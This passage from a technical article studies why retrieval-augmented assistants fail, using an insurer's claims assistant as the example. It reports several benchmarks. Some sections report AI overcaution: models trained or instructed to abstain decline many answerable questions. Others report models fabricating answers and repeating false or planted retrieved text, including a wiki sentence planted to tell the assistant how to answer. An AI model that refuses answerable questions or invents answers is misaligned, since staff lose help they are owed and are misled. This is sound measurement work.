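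d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. The proof counts volumes. Two different sets need two different query vectors, and the gap forces these at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the query vectors therefore do not overlap, and all of them lie inside one ball of radius 1 + γ, which has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them.

For a million documents and γ = 0.1, the bound is 12 dimensions for pairs, 52 for sets of ten and 425 for sets of a hundred. Web-scale search mostly uses vectors with fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest in research have about 4,096. If the insurer had 10,000 chunks and wanted to be able to retrieve every possible set of ten, the bound would be only 33, so the proof alone does not explain misses at that size.

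Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT, which has 50,000 short documents, each listing things that a person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?", each with two correct documents. The correct documents come from a group of 46, and the questions cover nearly every pair in that group. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20 percent of the correct documents into their top 100 results. Models with longer vectors did better, but none came close to solving it.

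Later work suggests that the number of dimensions in the vectors is seldom the obstacle. *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows that about 2k dimensions are enough to retrieve every set of up to k documents from a collection of any size, if the gap can be arbitrarily small. It also shows that in a large collection the gap cannot exceed about 1/√k, however many dimensions the vectors have. For sets of a hundred documents, that limit is about 0.1. Weller and colleagues' figure of 425 assumes a gap of 0.2, which no number of dimensions could achieve for sets of that size. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) proves that vectors can come close to the best possible gap with a number of dimensions that grows only as k·log n, where n is the number of documents in the collection.

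Weller and colleagues had run an experiment in which they adjusted the vectors directly, with no language involved, until every pair of documents could be retrieved. The required dimension rose steadily with the number of documents. Bangachev and colleagues also revisited this experiment with a different training objective, and the required dimension stayed close to five, the theoretical minimum for pairs.

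In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) left the document vectors of 20 datasets unchanged and used the known correct documents to compute a good query vector for each question. On nearly all the datasets, these vectors retrieved at least 95 percent of the correct documents. Real encoders, which receive only the question, rarely exceeded 50 percent and often stayed below 25. One encoder trained on LIMIT questions retrieved every correct document for those questions but only 6.8 percent for new ones. The insurer's r should be much higher than these encoders' scores, because many of the datasets are hard by design. But longer vectors alone would probably not raise it much, since good query vectors nearly always existed and the encoders did not produce them.

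### Keyword, hybrid and agent-driven search

Keyword search ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. In effect it uses a vector with one dimension for every word in the vocabulary, so the bound barely limits it. BM25, the standard method, came close to a perfect score on LIMIT. But keyword search can miss a passage that uses different words from the query. A claims handler who types "empty" could miss a clause that says "unoccupied". When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in a 46-document version of LIMIT with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89 percent and one embedding model's fell by 39 percent.

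Hybrid search runs both methods and merges the two lists, so each can find passages the other misses. Merging can also lose passages. In one common scheme, a passage's score is the sum of 1/(60 + rank) over the lists in which it appears. A passage ranked first in the keyword list but absent from the other scores 0.0164, less than the 0.0182 of a passage ranked 50th in both.

An agent can search for each passage separately. The limit that Weller and colleagues proved applies to a single query, so it does not restrict what several queries can return together. But the agent still has to write the right queries. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tests whether systems can find the earlier papers that inspired a piece of research. An ordinary retriever's top 100 results contained 70 percent of the correct papers, and agents found almost none of the rest. About two-thirds of the correct papers in an agent's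 search results came from its first search, which used the query as written. An agent that wrote its own text-matching commands kept only 8 percent of the correct papers that were in the retriever's top 100. Inspiration is an unusually loose link between documents, and agents do better where one fact leads to the next.

### What the model does after a miss

After a miss, the model usually has passages on the right topic that do not contain the answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *Sufficient Context*, using leading models of the time. They call a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, even a false one, so the 2024 clause alone could count as sufficient for the claims handler's question. When the context was insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. They were still right 35 to 62 percent of the time,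 partly from knowledge learned in training and partly because some questions had only two possible answers. On private policy documents, b should be lower, since the model can do little but guess.

Adding documents also reduced abstention. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1 percent of questions without retrieval and 52 percent with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100 percent to 18.6 percent. Some of this drop is intended, since the documents supplied many of the answers. But Joren and colleagues suggest that the presence of context may make a model more confident, whether or not the context contains the answer.

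The obvious remedy is to tell the model to answer only from the retrieved passages. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) measured the harm this can do. The study is mainly about tampered documents, but this comparison used untampered ones. A compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, answered general-knowledge questions under three conditions. In the first, it got three retrieved passages and a strict instruction to use only the context and otherwise reply "Not enough information". In the second, it got no passages and was told to use its own knowledge. In the third, it got the strict instruction with three true but irrelevant passages.

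| What the model received | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages, strict instruction | 77.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| No passages, own knowledge | 83.7% | 0% | 16.3% |
| Irrelevant passages, strict instruction | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The model answered more questions correctly without retrieved documents than with them. When asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it named the San Francisco 49ers without passages but replied "Not enough information" with them. The search had missed the needed passage for the questions the model lost this way. Retrieval did cut wrong answers from 16.3 to 10.2 percent, so an organisation that would rather get no answer than a wrong one might still prefer it. Each condition had 147 runs but only 37 distinct questions, and the instructions differed between conditions, which makes the comparison inexact.

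If the model always obeys a strict rule, b is zero. Retrieval then improves accuracy only if r·a exceeds the accuracy without documents. With a = 0.95 and the 83.7 percent measured here, r would have to be above 0.88. The insurer's model, however, probably never saw the policies in training and would do badly without documents, so the rule would lose few correct answers other than lucky guesses.

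The model always declined to answer when given irrelevant passages, but that result would probably not carry over to most real misses, since the passages a search returns by mistake tend to resemble the right one. Zeng, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic RAG*, argue that similarity search makes this worse because it always returns something close. In their system, LogicalRAG, an agent writes queries with required words, exact phrases and exclusions. If no document meets the conditions, the search returns nothing, which is a clearer sign that the evidence is missing.

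Researchers tested how an agent responds when search misses the needed passage by removing the passages needed to answer 1,200 questions from three datasets. With hybrid search, the agent refused 76.7 percent of the questions and gave wrong, unsupported answers to 12.8 percent. With LogicalRAG, the same agent refused 82.8 percent and gave wrong answers to 8.3 percent. The remaining answers were correct despite the missing evidence. For an insurer with 1,000 such misses a week, these rates would mean 83 wrong answers with LogicalRAG, compared with 128 with hybrid search.

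The improvement reduced accuracy only slightly when the evidence was present. On a Wikipedia-sized collection, LogicalRAG answered 71.7 percent of questions correctly and the hybrid version 71.6 percent. But LogicalRAG was about three points behind when a much smaller model wrote the queries, and almost seven points behind on one of the smaller collections even with the strongest model.

A developer can also add a failure signal to an ordinary search tool. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) describes a small statistical model that uses the search scores to estimate whether a search has succeeded, and withholds the results when it probably has not. Its threshold is set so that it wrongly withholds results in at most 5 percent of the answerable cases in the calibration data. If the insurer's documents could answer nearly all of its 10,000 weekly questions, that limit would permit up to about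 500 such errors a week.

### The cost of abstaining too often

False refusals can become far more common than that. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a test of abstention in retrieval systems, includes two small models that their developers had trained to abstain whenever the retrieved documents do not state the answer. After this training, the smaller model correctly declined 89.3 percent of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7 percent. But it attempted only 43.6 percent of the answerable questions, while every system without this training attempted at least 78.7 percent. The larger model showed the same pattern.

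The training did not teach the models to decline specifically the questions they would have got wrong. On the 395 answerable questions that the smaller model declined, the other systems were right 65.7 percent of the time. On the questions it attempted, the smaller model was about as accurate as before training. Part of the loss comes from a difference in rules, since *DeclineCraft* also accepts answers based on knowledge stored in the model's weights. The effect on the insurer's staff would be much the same, because more than half of the questions the assistant could have answered would go to a colleague instead.

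Joren and colleagues propose deciding outside the answering model whether to show its answer. One model judges whether the context is sufficient, the answering model rates its own confidence, and a simple formula combines the two into a score. The application withholds answers that score below a threshold, which the developer can raise for medical advice and lower for casual use. Among the answers shown, the share that were correct rose by 2 to 10 percent. But the combined score worked no better than the model's own confidence for Gemma 27B on a set of questions that each needed several passages, where only 18.4 percent of its answers were correct.

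## Wrong answers with the right document in the prompt

A model can give a wrong answer even when the search returns the passage it needs. At the 95 percent accuracy assumed earlier, the insurer's assistant would give 450 wrong answers a week with the right passage in its prompt. Models did better than that when Choi and colleagues supplied the right evidence for their retail questions. On other tests, the error rate ranges from zero to more than half, depending on the model, the length of the documents and the kind of question.

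A retrieved passage, like an instruction, only changes the probabilities of the next words. The 2026 clause makes "30" far more likely to follow "the limit is". But the other passages, the handler's wording and everything the model learned in training also affect that probability, so the model sometimes writes a different number.

### Eight kinds of error

Leung and colleagues traced many wrong answers to the search, and they also classified the errors that arise when the model writes its answer. The table gives an insurance example of each of their eight types. The counts come from the researchers' system after they improved its chunking and search.

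| Type | How it might look at the insurer | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | The exclusion applies after more than 30 days in a row, but the assistant adds up separate absences over a year | 164 |
| Fabricated content | The assistant gives the right limit, then adds a 14-day deadline for appeals that no passage mentions | 53 |
| Incomplete answer | It says that the policy covers burst pipes and leaves out the exclusion for empty homes | 26 |
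| Numerical error | The house stood empty from 1 April to 16 May, and the assistant counts 25 days instead of 45 | 19 |
| Chronological inconsistency | It says that the pipe burst before the policy began, although the dates show the opposite | 13 |
| Contextual misalignment | The handler asks whether the policy covers the damage, and the assistant explains how to submit a claim | 8 |
| Abstention failure | No passage mentions garden sheds, and the assistant says that the policy excludes them | 5 |
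| Parametric overreliance | The policy calls a home empty when nobody sleeps there, but the assistant uses a meaning it learned in training, a home without furniture | 0 |

Misreading made up 164 of these 288 errors (57 percent). Fabricated content, which is what most people mean by hallucination, made up 53 (18 percent). These counts come from an automatic classifier that chose the same error type as human annotators only 40.3 percent of the time. Misreading was probably still more common than fabrication, but the order of the smaller types could easily be wrong.

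Leung and colleagues count mixed-up facts as misinterpretation. They asked their system what sentences two defendants had received. It gave the right sentence for one, then said the other had the right to appeal within 30 days. The insurer's assistant could make the same mistake by quoting the clause number from the home policy and the time limit from the landlord policy. Every detail in that answer appears somewhere in the context, so a program that only checked whether each detail was there would pass it.

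An omitted qualifier is even harder to notice, because each sentence in the answer is true and supported by a passage. If the answer says that a policy covers burst pipes but omits an exclusion, a claims handler has no reason to suspect one. A bad chunk boundary can produce the same answer by keeping the exclusion out of the prompt, but here the exclusion was in the prompt and the model omitted it.

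The error types overlap. When the system was asked for a company's total liabilities, which the documents did not state, it calculated $85 million by adding and subtracting five figures. Leung and colleagues call this parametric overreliance because the method came from the model's general knowledge of finance. It could also count as a failure to abstain, and a developer trying to prevent it would probably treat it as one.

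### Questions that the documents do not answer

A tester who wants to measure invention separately from other errors has to know for certain what the documents leave out, which is hard to establish for ordinary documents. Roig's *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) describes a test that starts from the facts rather than from existing documents. JV Roig, who designed the method, works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software to businesses.

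Software fills a database with invented entities and facts about them. Templates then turn the records into readable documents, with no language model involved. Because the database holds every fact, a program can write the questions, work out the right answers and score the replies. Some questions need one document, and others need facts from several, for example to count or compare. A third group tests for fabrication with questions about an entity that appears nowhere in the documents, or about a detail that a specific document lacks. For the insurer, these would be a question about a policy it has never sold and a question about the time limit in a policy that has none.

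Roig gave these questions to 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with documents totalling about 32K, 128K or 200K tokens. Each model ran eight times at each of four temperatures, and the runs used 172 billion tokens in total. The rates below are the share of probe questions that received an invented answer, at the temperature and on the hardware that worked best for each model.

| Length of the documents | Models tested | Lowest rate | Median rate | Models below 10% |
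|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32K tokens | 35 | 1.19% | 25.8% | 7 |
| 128K tokens | 26 | 3.19% | 30.1% | 5 |
| 200K tokens | 11 | 10.25% | 41.0% | 0 |

The rise in the lowest rate overstates the effect of length, because GLM 4.5, the best model at 32K and 128K, does not accept 200K tokens. The rate for Qwen3 Next, the best model at 200K, rose much less, from 7.04 percent at 32K to 7.99 percent at 128K and 10.25 percent at 200K. GLM 4.6 started from the same 7.04 percent and reached 69.53 percent. Between 32K and 128K, the rate rose for 19 of the 26 models and fell for seven. A developer therefore cannot predict a model's performance on long documents from its score on shorter ones.

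These rates apply only to questions that the documents don't answer. If the insurer received 500 such questions among its 10,000 each week, the best rate at 32K would mean about six invented answers a week and the median rate about 129.

Models that were similarly good at finding facts differed greatly in how often they invented them. At 32K, GLM 4.5 Air answered 91.47 percent of the single-document questions correctly, and Llama 3.1 70B answered 90.18 percent. But GLM 4.5 Air invented answers to 3.37 percent of the probes, and Llama 3.1 70B to 49.50 percent. Size did not explain the difference, since the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, invented answers to 26.51 percent. Roig infers that developers have to train resistance to fabrication separately. The results fit that inference, but the study did not examine how the models were trained. All seven models with fabrication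 rates below 10 percent found more than 91 percent of the facts, so in this test the models that rarely invented answers were also good at finding facts.

Many developers set the temperature to zero in the hope of more factual answers. Across 90 combinations of model, length and hardware, zero gave the best overall accuracy in 54 and the lowest fabrication rate in 42. The second count doesn't support Roig's conclusion that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models, because it compares zero with the best of three other settings (0.4, 0.7 and 1.0). If temperature made no difference, zero would have the lowest rate in about a quarter of the combinations, and it did in 47 percent. The differences were also small, with a median gap at 32K of about two percentage points in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperature.

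A temperature of zero causes a clearer problem with long documents. If repeating the last phrase becomes the most likely continuation, the model repeats it until it reaches the output limit. At 200K tokens, GLM 4.7 did this in 2.59 percent of its answers at temperature zero and 0.05 percent at temperature 1.0.

### A test in which no model invented an answer

For the second experiment in *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav generated another invented world without using a language model, with 8,780 star systems, guilds and creatures, each with a short list of attributes. The five models from the instruction test received between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of it, as far as each model's limit allowed. The result was very different, with no invented answers in 5,760 probes about facts that the text never stated.

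Eliav also asked questions with a false premise, such as whether a star is 500,000 kilometres wide when the text gives 412,000. A claims handler does the same by asking the assistant to confirm that the limit is 60 days. The models seldom agreed with the false figure, at most 8.3 percent of the time in any condition, but they refused to answer more often as the text grew longer. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of these questions at 2,000 tokens, 70.4 percent at 64,000 and 89.6 percent at 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 15.4 percent at 2,000 tokens and 78.8 percent at 512,000, although it accepts up to a million. Gemini 3.5 Flash refused 25 percent at 512,000. A refusal is safer for the insurer than a wrong limit, but in these tests the correct figure was in the text.

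Three of Eliav's five models come from Anthropic and Google, whose models Roig did not test, and that probably explains part of the difference between the studies. It cannot explain all of it, because the results also differ for Qwen models. Eliav's two Qwen models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, invented nothing either. In Roig's study, the four Qwen models with 30 to 32 billion parameters invented answers to between 21 and 40 percent of the probes at 32K.

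Eliav's questions may also have been easier to decline. They were about missing attributes of entities that did appear in the text, so a model could find the short entry and see that the attribute was not there. A model has to rule out the whole collection, including entities with similar records, before it can decline one of Roig's questions about an entity that does not exist.

Eliav counts any refusal as a correct response to an absent-fact probe, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. This probably explains some of the zeros with very long texts, but not those with short texts, because at 2,000 tokens four of the five models refused fewer than 4 percent of the false-premise questions and still invented nothing. The 5,760 probes also contain only about 120 different questions, repeated across models, formats and runs. If these were a random sample of possible questions,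 zero failures would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2.5 percent, which is higher than the rate for the best model in Roig's study at 32K.

A low fabrication rate is possible, but a developer cannot assume it. Roig recommends testing with questions whose answers are known to be missing from the documents, using prompts as long as those the application will use. The insurer could write a hundred such questions about its own policies in a day or two. It would also need a set of answerable questions, to catch a model that passes by refusing everything.

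### Length and position in the context

Early long-context models used facts near the beginning or end of a prompt more reliably than facts in the middle. As Eliav recounts, *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) documented this effect across six families of models and gave it its usual name. Developers responded by putting the most important passage first or last.

The effect has largely disappeared for simple questions and moderate lengths. Eliav placed the needed facts 10, 50 and 90 percent of the way through the text. With texts of up to 64,000 tokens, every model answered at least 98 percent of the recall questions correctly in every format. About a third of the questions concerned facts in the middle, so accuracy on those would have been about 94 percent even if they had accounted for every miss.

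Beyond that length the models diverged. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 recalled 82 to 87 percent of the facts from prose, a table or a markdown list, but only 38.3 percent from plain lines without markup. Claude Sonnet 5 recalled between 85 and 97 percent at 256,000 tokens, depending on the format, and between 67 and 87 percent at 512,000. Gemini 3.5 Flash still recalled at least 93 percent at 512,000. No format was best throughout. Plain lines were the worst format for Claude Haiku 4.5 but the best for Claude Sonnet 5 at 512,000 tokens. Each figure comes from 20 questions asked three times, so differences of a few points mean little. Some of the failures were again refusals. In three out of four of its failures on the longest markdown text, Claude Sonnet 5 replied that it had insufficient information.

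Accuracy falls more in long prompts when a question needs several documents. In Roig's test, Qwen3 Coder 480B answered about 93 percent of both single-document and multi-document questions correctly at 32K tokens. At 200K tokens, it answered 81.71 percent of single-document questions correctly but only 60.70 percent of multi-document questions. The longer contexts also contained more documents, and therefore more similar records, so the test does not separate the effect of length from that of similar records.

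The insurer's ordinary prompt is short by these standards. Five passages of 300 words come to about 2,000 tokens, a length at which Eliav's models hardly ever missed a fact. If the developers dropped the search step and pasted in twelve whole policy editions of 15,000 words each, the prompt would grow to about 240,000 tokens. An agent that searches many times and keeps all its results can reach similar lengths even if nobody planned it.

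### Errors that return later in a conversation

A conversation also lengthens the context, partly by adding the model's own earlier answers. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 of its 950 opening questions: 200 about programming and 100 each about legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines. A second model read each answer and asked two follow-up questions, for three turns per conversation. The model under test had to cite a source for its factual claims. It received no documents, but some versions could search the web.

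For the first three subjects, the researchers drew five claims from each answer, and an automated judge looked up the cited sources. They counted a claim as a hallucination if its source did not exist, was misdescribed or did not support the claim. For programming, they counted a whole answer as a hallucination if it used a package, function or setting that does not exist. The table gives the hallucination rates of the two models they tested both ways.

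| | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Web search helped a great deal with research and medicine, but it left GPT-5.2 slightly worse at law and Claude Opus 4.5 slightly worse at programming. With web search, only 6 to 7 percent of claims on the research questions cited a missing or misdescribed source. Far more often, the source was real but did not support the claim, which happened in 51.6 percent of cases for GPT-5.2 and 29.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5.

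Some of this apparent misreading is a search problem. Many research papers exist mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they found, so the models may have worked from summaries. The judge was also imperfect. On about 120 claims, it agreed with human annotators 87.9 percent of the time about whether the source supported the claim, while the two annotators agreed with each other 92.5 percent of the time. The researchers also chose hard questions that asked for detailed, cited answers on specialised subjects. A staff assistant that answers from a few policy clauses should do considerably better.

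The effect of earlier turns is more likely to carry over. In the subjects that required citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. Depending on the model, 3 to 20 percent of the wrong references in the first answer appeared again later. Suppose the insurer's assistant tells the claims handler, who then asks for a letter to the customer, that the limit is 60 days. The wrong answer is now in the context along with the clause that contradicts it, and the letter may well repeat it. Starting a new conversation removes the wrong answer, but a handler would only think to do this if they suspected an error.

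Programming conversations, by contrast, had fewer hallucinations in later turns. Fan and colleagues explain that these conversations tended to narrow from building a whole program to repairing one function, which gave the model fewer opportunities to make things up.

In a separate test with 350 short questions and no documents, the models usually declined to answer questions about made-up artworks and papers but guessed more often about real, obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training data contains traces of obscure items, enough to make a guess worthwhile. If the same holds for supplied documents, testing a model with questions about things that do not exist could make it look safer than it is. The insurer's staff will often ask about a rare optional cover that the passages mention once and do not explain, but seldom about a policy that was never sold.

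### What has improved in newer models

Among models from the same supplier, newer and larger ones generally did better on *HALLUHARD*. Without extended thinking, GPT-5.2 had an average hallucination rate of 58.8 percent, compared with 71.8 percent for GPT-5 and 85.1 percent for the small GPT-5-nano. Reasoning before answering helped some models but not others. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4 percent with no reasoning to 25.7 percent with the most, though not steadily, while Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45 percent at every setting. More reasoning also tended to produce longer answers with more claims, which created more chances for error.

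Public leaderboards show progress on easier tasks. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, has ranked models since 2023 by how often their summaries of a supplied document add something the document does not support. The best models eventually scored too close together for the ranking to separate them, so the company replaced its documents with a harder set. Its researchers Tamber, Bao and colleagues write in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that models given relevant context still frequently contradict it or add information it does not support. The detection model that scores the summaries also makes mistakes, so small differences between the leading models would mean little even with harder documents.

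In August 2026, Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* reported how often much newer models fabricate answers about long documents. Each of its 204 questions asks for a figure that the document does not contain, and a model scores by not making one up. Claude Fable 5, run as an agent, scored 100 percent, GPT-5.5 98.1 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6 percent. Two freely downloadable models, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7, scored 94.6 and 94.5 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 81.4 percent, so a recent model from a leading supplier can still invent an answer to almost one question in five. With 204 questions, even a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5 percent.

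If these rates applied to the 500 unanswerable questions a week in the earlier example, GPT-5.5 would invent about 10 answers and Claude Opus 4.8 about 93. The insurer's much shorter prompts should lower both numbers, but its developers would have to test each model on their own unanswerable questions to find out by how much.

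## Retrieved text that is false, out of scope or planted

A model can also read a passage correctly and give a wrong answer because of it. Suppose a page on the insurer's staff wiki gives the limit for empty homes as 60 days, and the search returns that page but not the 2026 clause. Without documents, the assistant might have declined to answer or guessed the common limit of 30 days. With the wiki page in its prompt, it answers "60 days" and cites the page, as its developers told it to.

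The developers usually want this behaviour, because an assistant that relied on its own memory instead would not follow the policies. But a passage that closely matches the question can still be false, or true only of another edition, year or customer.

| Kind of text | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|
| False | A wiki page gives the 2026 limit as 60 days |
| True but out of scope | The search returns the 2024 clause for a customer whose policy began in 2026 |
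| Contradictory | The prompt contains both the wiki page and the 2026 clause |
| Planted | Somebody with access to the wiki changes the figure on purpose, or adds a sentence telling the assistant how to answer |

Researchers call a clash between a passage and what the model learned in training a knowledge conflict. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped names in passages and found that models tended to answer from memory, as Setiawan (2026) recounts in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*. Xie and colleagues showed in 2024 that these swaps had been too crude, because models readily followed contradictory passages that were coherent and convincing. Wan and colleagues found that models favour passages that look relevant over those with signs of credibility, such as scientific references or a neutral tone, according to the review of earlier results in *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen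 and colleagues, 2025).

### What false documents cost

In *RAGStress*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) measured the benefit of correct documents and the harm of false ones on the same 700 multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. For each question, the document store held a short article with the right answer and 12 damaged versions of it. The false versions gave a plausible wrong answer in the same confident style, much like an outdated figure left in place after a policy change. In the mixed condition, which searched the whole store, about 79 percent of the returned passages were damaged, though only half of the damaged versions supported a wrong answer.

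| Share of questions answered correctly | No documents | Correct documents | False documents | Mixed store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 99.7% | 74.7% | 95.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 99.4% | 52.2% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 99.9% | 50.4% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 100% | 29.9% | 81.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 98.6% | 27.2% | 74.7% |

All five models did worse with false documents than with none. Claude Opus 4.6 lost about four points, while Qwen3-32B, which had scored higher than Opus without documents, lost more than 50. A model that knows more is therefore not necessarily harder to mislead. Passages with topical filler in place of useful content lowered scores by five points or less on average, so these models handled useless text much better than fluent but false text.

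The table also gives a rough idea of how bad a document store must be before retrieval stops paying. Let n be the accuracy without documents, c with correct ones and f with false ones. If a share w of questions retrieves only false documents and the rest only correct ones, retrieval helps as long as

w < (c − n) / (c − f)

The limit is 84 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 24 percent for Qwen3-32B. For questions about the insurer's own policies, n is close to zero, so retrieval helps at nearly any w. The insurer should keep its search step but expect the assistant to repeat most of the false figures in its documents.

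The correct articles were unusually helpful because each answered its question directly. The models had also probably seen many of the questions in training. The comparison between columns should be more reliable than any single figure.

### A true passage about the wrong year

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MISLEADQA*, tested whether a true passage can mislead a model in the same way. Their 959 multiple-choice questions each have one right answer, three wrong ones and the option "Insufficient information". One item asks for Nebraska's basic state minimum wage on January 1, 1997, which was $4.25 an hour. It comes with three passages, each a single sentence:

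| Passage | Date given | Wage given |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | January 1, 1997 | $4.25 |
| Out of scope, but true | January 1, 1998 | $5.15 |
| False | January 1, 1997 | $5.15 |

The out-of-scope and false passages support the same wrong answer, $5.15. Other items change the place or the entity instead of the date. In one, the question is about the population of Adams Township in Clinton County, Ohio, but the out-of-scope passage describes the Adams Township in Coshocton County.

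The researchers gave these questions to six freely downloadable models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they analyzed only the questions it had answered correctly without a passage (388 to 512 per model), so every error was a change from a right answer to a wrong one. The table shows how often the models switched to the wrong answer that the misleading passage supported.

| Passages in the prompt | Out-of-scope passage | False passage |
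|---|---|---|
| Misleading passage alone | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| Gold passage first, misleading passage second | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Misleading passage first, gold passage second | 1.4% | 38.1% |
| Both passages, average of the two orders | 0.9% | 21.0% |

When given only a true passage about the wrong year, place or entity, these models changed almost three in ten of their right answers to the wrong answer the passage supported. Counting abstentions and other errors, they lost 43 percent of their right answers. Adding the gold passage nearly eliminated switches to the supported wrong answer, because the two passages are compatible and the question specifies which one applies. It did not have the same effect when the other passage was false, because the two passages then contradict each other.

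With the false passage, the order of the passages made a nearly tenfold difference. Search results usually reach the model in order of rank, so a false passage that ranks above the right one could do much more harm than one below it. Wang and colleagues placed the passages after the question, so their test does not separate the effect of being first from the effect of being nearest to the question.

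One model, OLMo 2 13B, chose the wrong answer 72.8 percent of the time with the out-of-scope passage alone. Excluding this model lowers the average from 29.3 to 20.6 percent. Some of the original right answers were lucky guesses. When the researchers sampled 200 questions and kept only those that a model answered correctly under three different orders of the options, the rates fell to 17.6 percent for out-of-scope passages and 57.9 percent for false ones. The kind of mismatch also mattered. Passages about a different entity with the same name misled the models in 73.6 percent of cases, compared with 7.6 percent for one set of questions about places. The insurer's documents contain many near-namesakes of this sort, such as a clause 14 in every edition of every policy.

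A model might choose the wrong answer because it does not detect the mismatch. Wang and colleagues checked this by asking the models, in separate requests, whether each passage applied to the question. The models judged the gold passage applicable every time but judged the out-of-scope passage inapplicable in only 62.4 percent of cases, although that passage explicitly stated its date, place or entity. They chose the wrong answer in 66.1 percent of cases where they judged the out-of-scope passage applicable, and in 20.3 percent of cases where they correctly judged it inapplicable. OLMo 2 13B again raises the average, but all six models made this error. Because judging and answering were separate requests, a model may have detected the mismatch in one and missed it in the other.

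A developer can instruct the model to use only passages that apply and to abstain if none does or if they conflict. When the model was given only the out-of-scope passage, this instruction cut misled answers from 29.3 to 15.1 percent, but it also raised abstentions from 12.2 to 77.9 percent and cut right answers from 56.8 to 7.0 percent. The insurer might accept that trade-off, since its assistant could answer few policy questions correctly from memory anyway. But the instruction also cut right answers from 98.7 to 91.3 percent when the model was given only the gold passage. A loss of that size would leave about 740 more of the insurer's 10,000 weekly questions without a right answer.

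### Enough evidence, but wrong

Setiawan's study, whose test is called GRAB-RAG, compares missing evidence with misleading evidence. It uses 1,000 questions, half of them typed into a search engine by ordinary users and half requiring facts from two passages. The same questions appear with four kinds of evidence, always in five passages:

- Supporting: all five contain relevant evidence for the right answer, with some passages repeated.
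- Degraded: two of the five are related passages without the answer.
- Missing: all five are related passages without the answer.
- Misleading: an edited passage supports a wrong answer, and the other four do not contain the answer.

To make the misleading passages, software replaced the right answer with something of the same type. For example, it changed the name of a song's singer from Tami Lynn to Anne Archer. A clean replacement was possible for 532 questions. Three small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, answered questions under five policies for when to abstain. The first policy did not mention abstention. The second included an instruction to abstain if the context did not contain enough information, and the third included an instruction to reason about this before deciding. The other two, described below, added a second pass.

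| Share of questions the models answered | Supporting | Degraded | Missing | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstention | 91.7% | 91.4% | 6.2% | 58.2% |
| Abstain if information is insufficient | 79.3% | 79.0% | 0.3% | 41.6% |
| Reason about sufficiency first | 78.5% | 76.0% | 0% | 37.8% |
| Compare with an answer from memory | 33.4% | 32.9% | 0.1% | 13.3% |
| Check passages against an answer from memory | 54.7% | 41.3% | 0.2% | 14.0% |

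The models should have answered in the first two columns and abstained in the last two. An explicit instruction worked almost perfectly when the evidence was missing, but the models still answered 41.6 percent of the questions for which the evidence was misleading. Across all five policies, 59.6 percent of the answers to these questions repeated the false name or figure, 36.2 percent were wrong in some other way and 4.3 percent were right.

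The instruction failed because it tells the model to check whether the context is sufficient, not whether it is true. A model can judge sufficiency by comparing the passages with the question, but the passages may contain nothing that would help it judge whether they are true. The edited passage supports an answer, so a model that followed the instruction perfectly would still name Anne Archer. Asking the model to reason longer about sufficiency doesn't change this, and it helped only slightly in Setiawan's test.

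The fourth and fifth policies use evidence from outside the passages by having the model answer once from the passages and once from memory. If the model has no answer from memory, or reports confidence below 50 out of 100, it gives the answer from the passages. Otherwise, under the fourth policy, the model abstains if the two answers differ. Under the fifth, a separate small model checks whether any passage contradicts the answer from memory, and the main model abstains if one does.

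With either check, the models answered about two-thirds fewer of the misleading questions. But comparing answers also discarded 49.8 percent of the correct answers based on good evidence, and checking passages discarded 31.0 percent. Suppose 100 of the insurer's 10,000 weekly questions retrieved a misleading passage and the rest had supporting evidence. At these rates, comparing answers would stop about 28 answers based on misleading evidence and withhold about 4,500 based on good evidence. Setiawan presents the checks as diagnostic tools and advises against deploying them.

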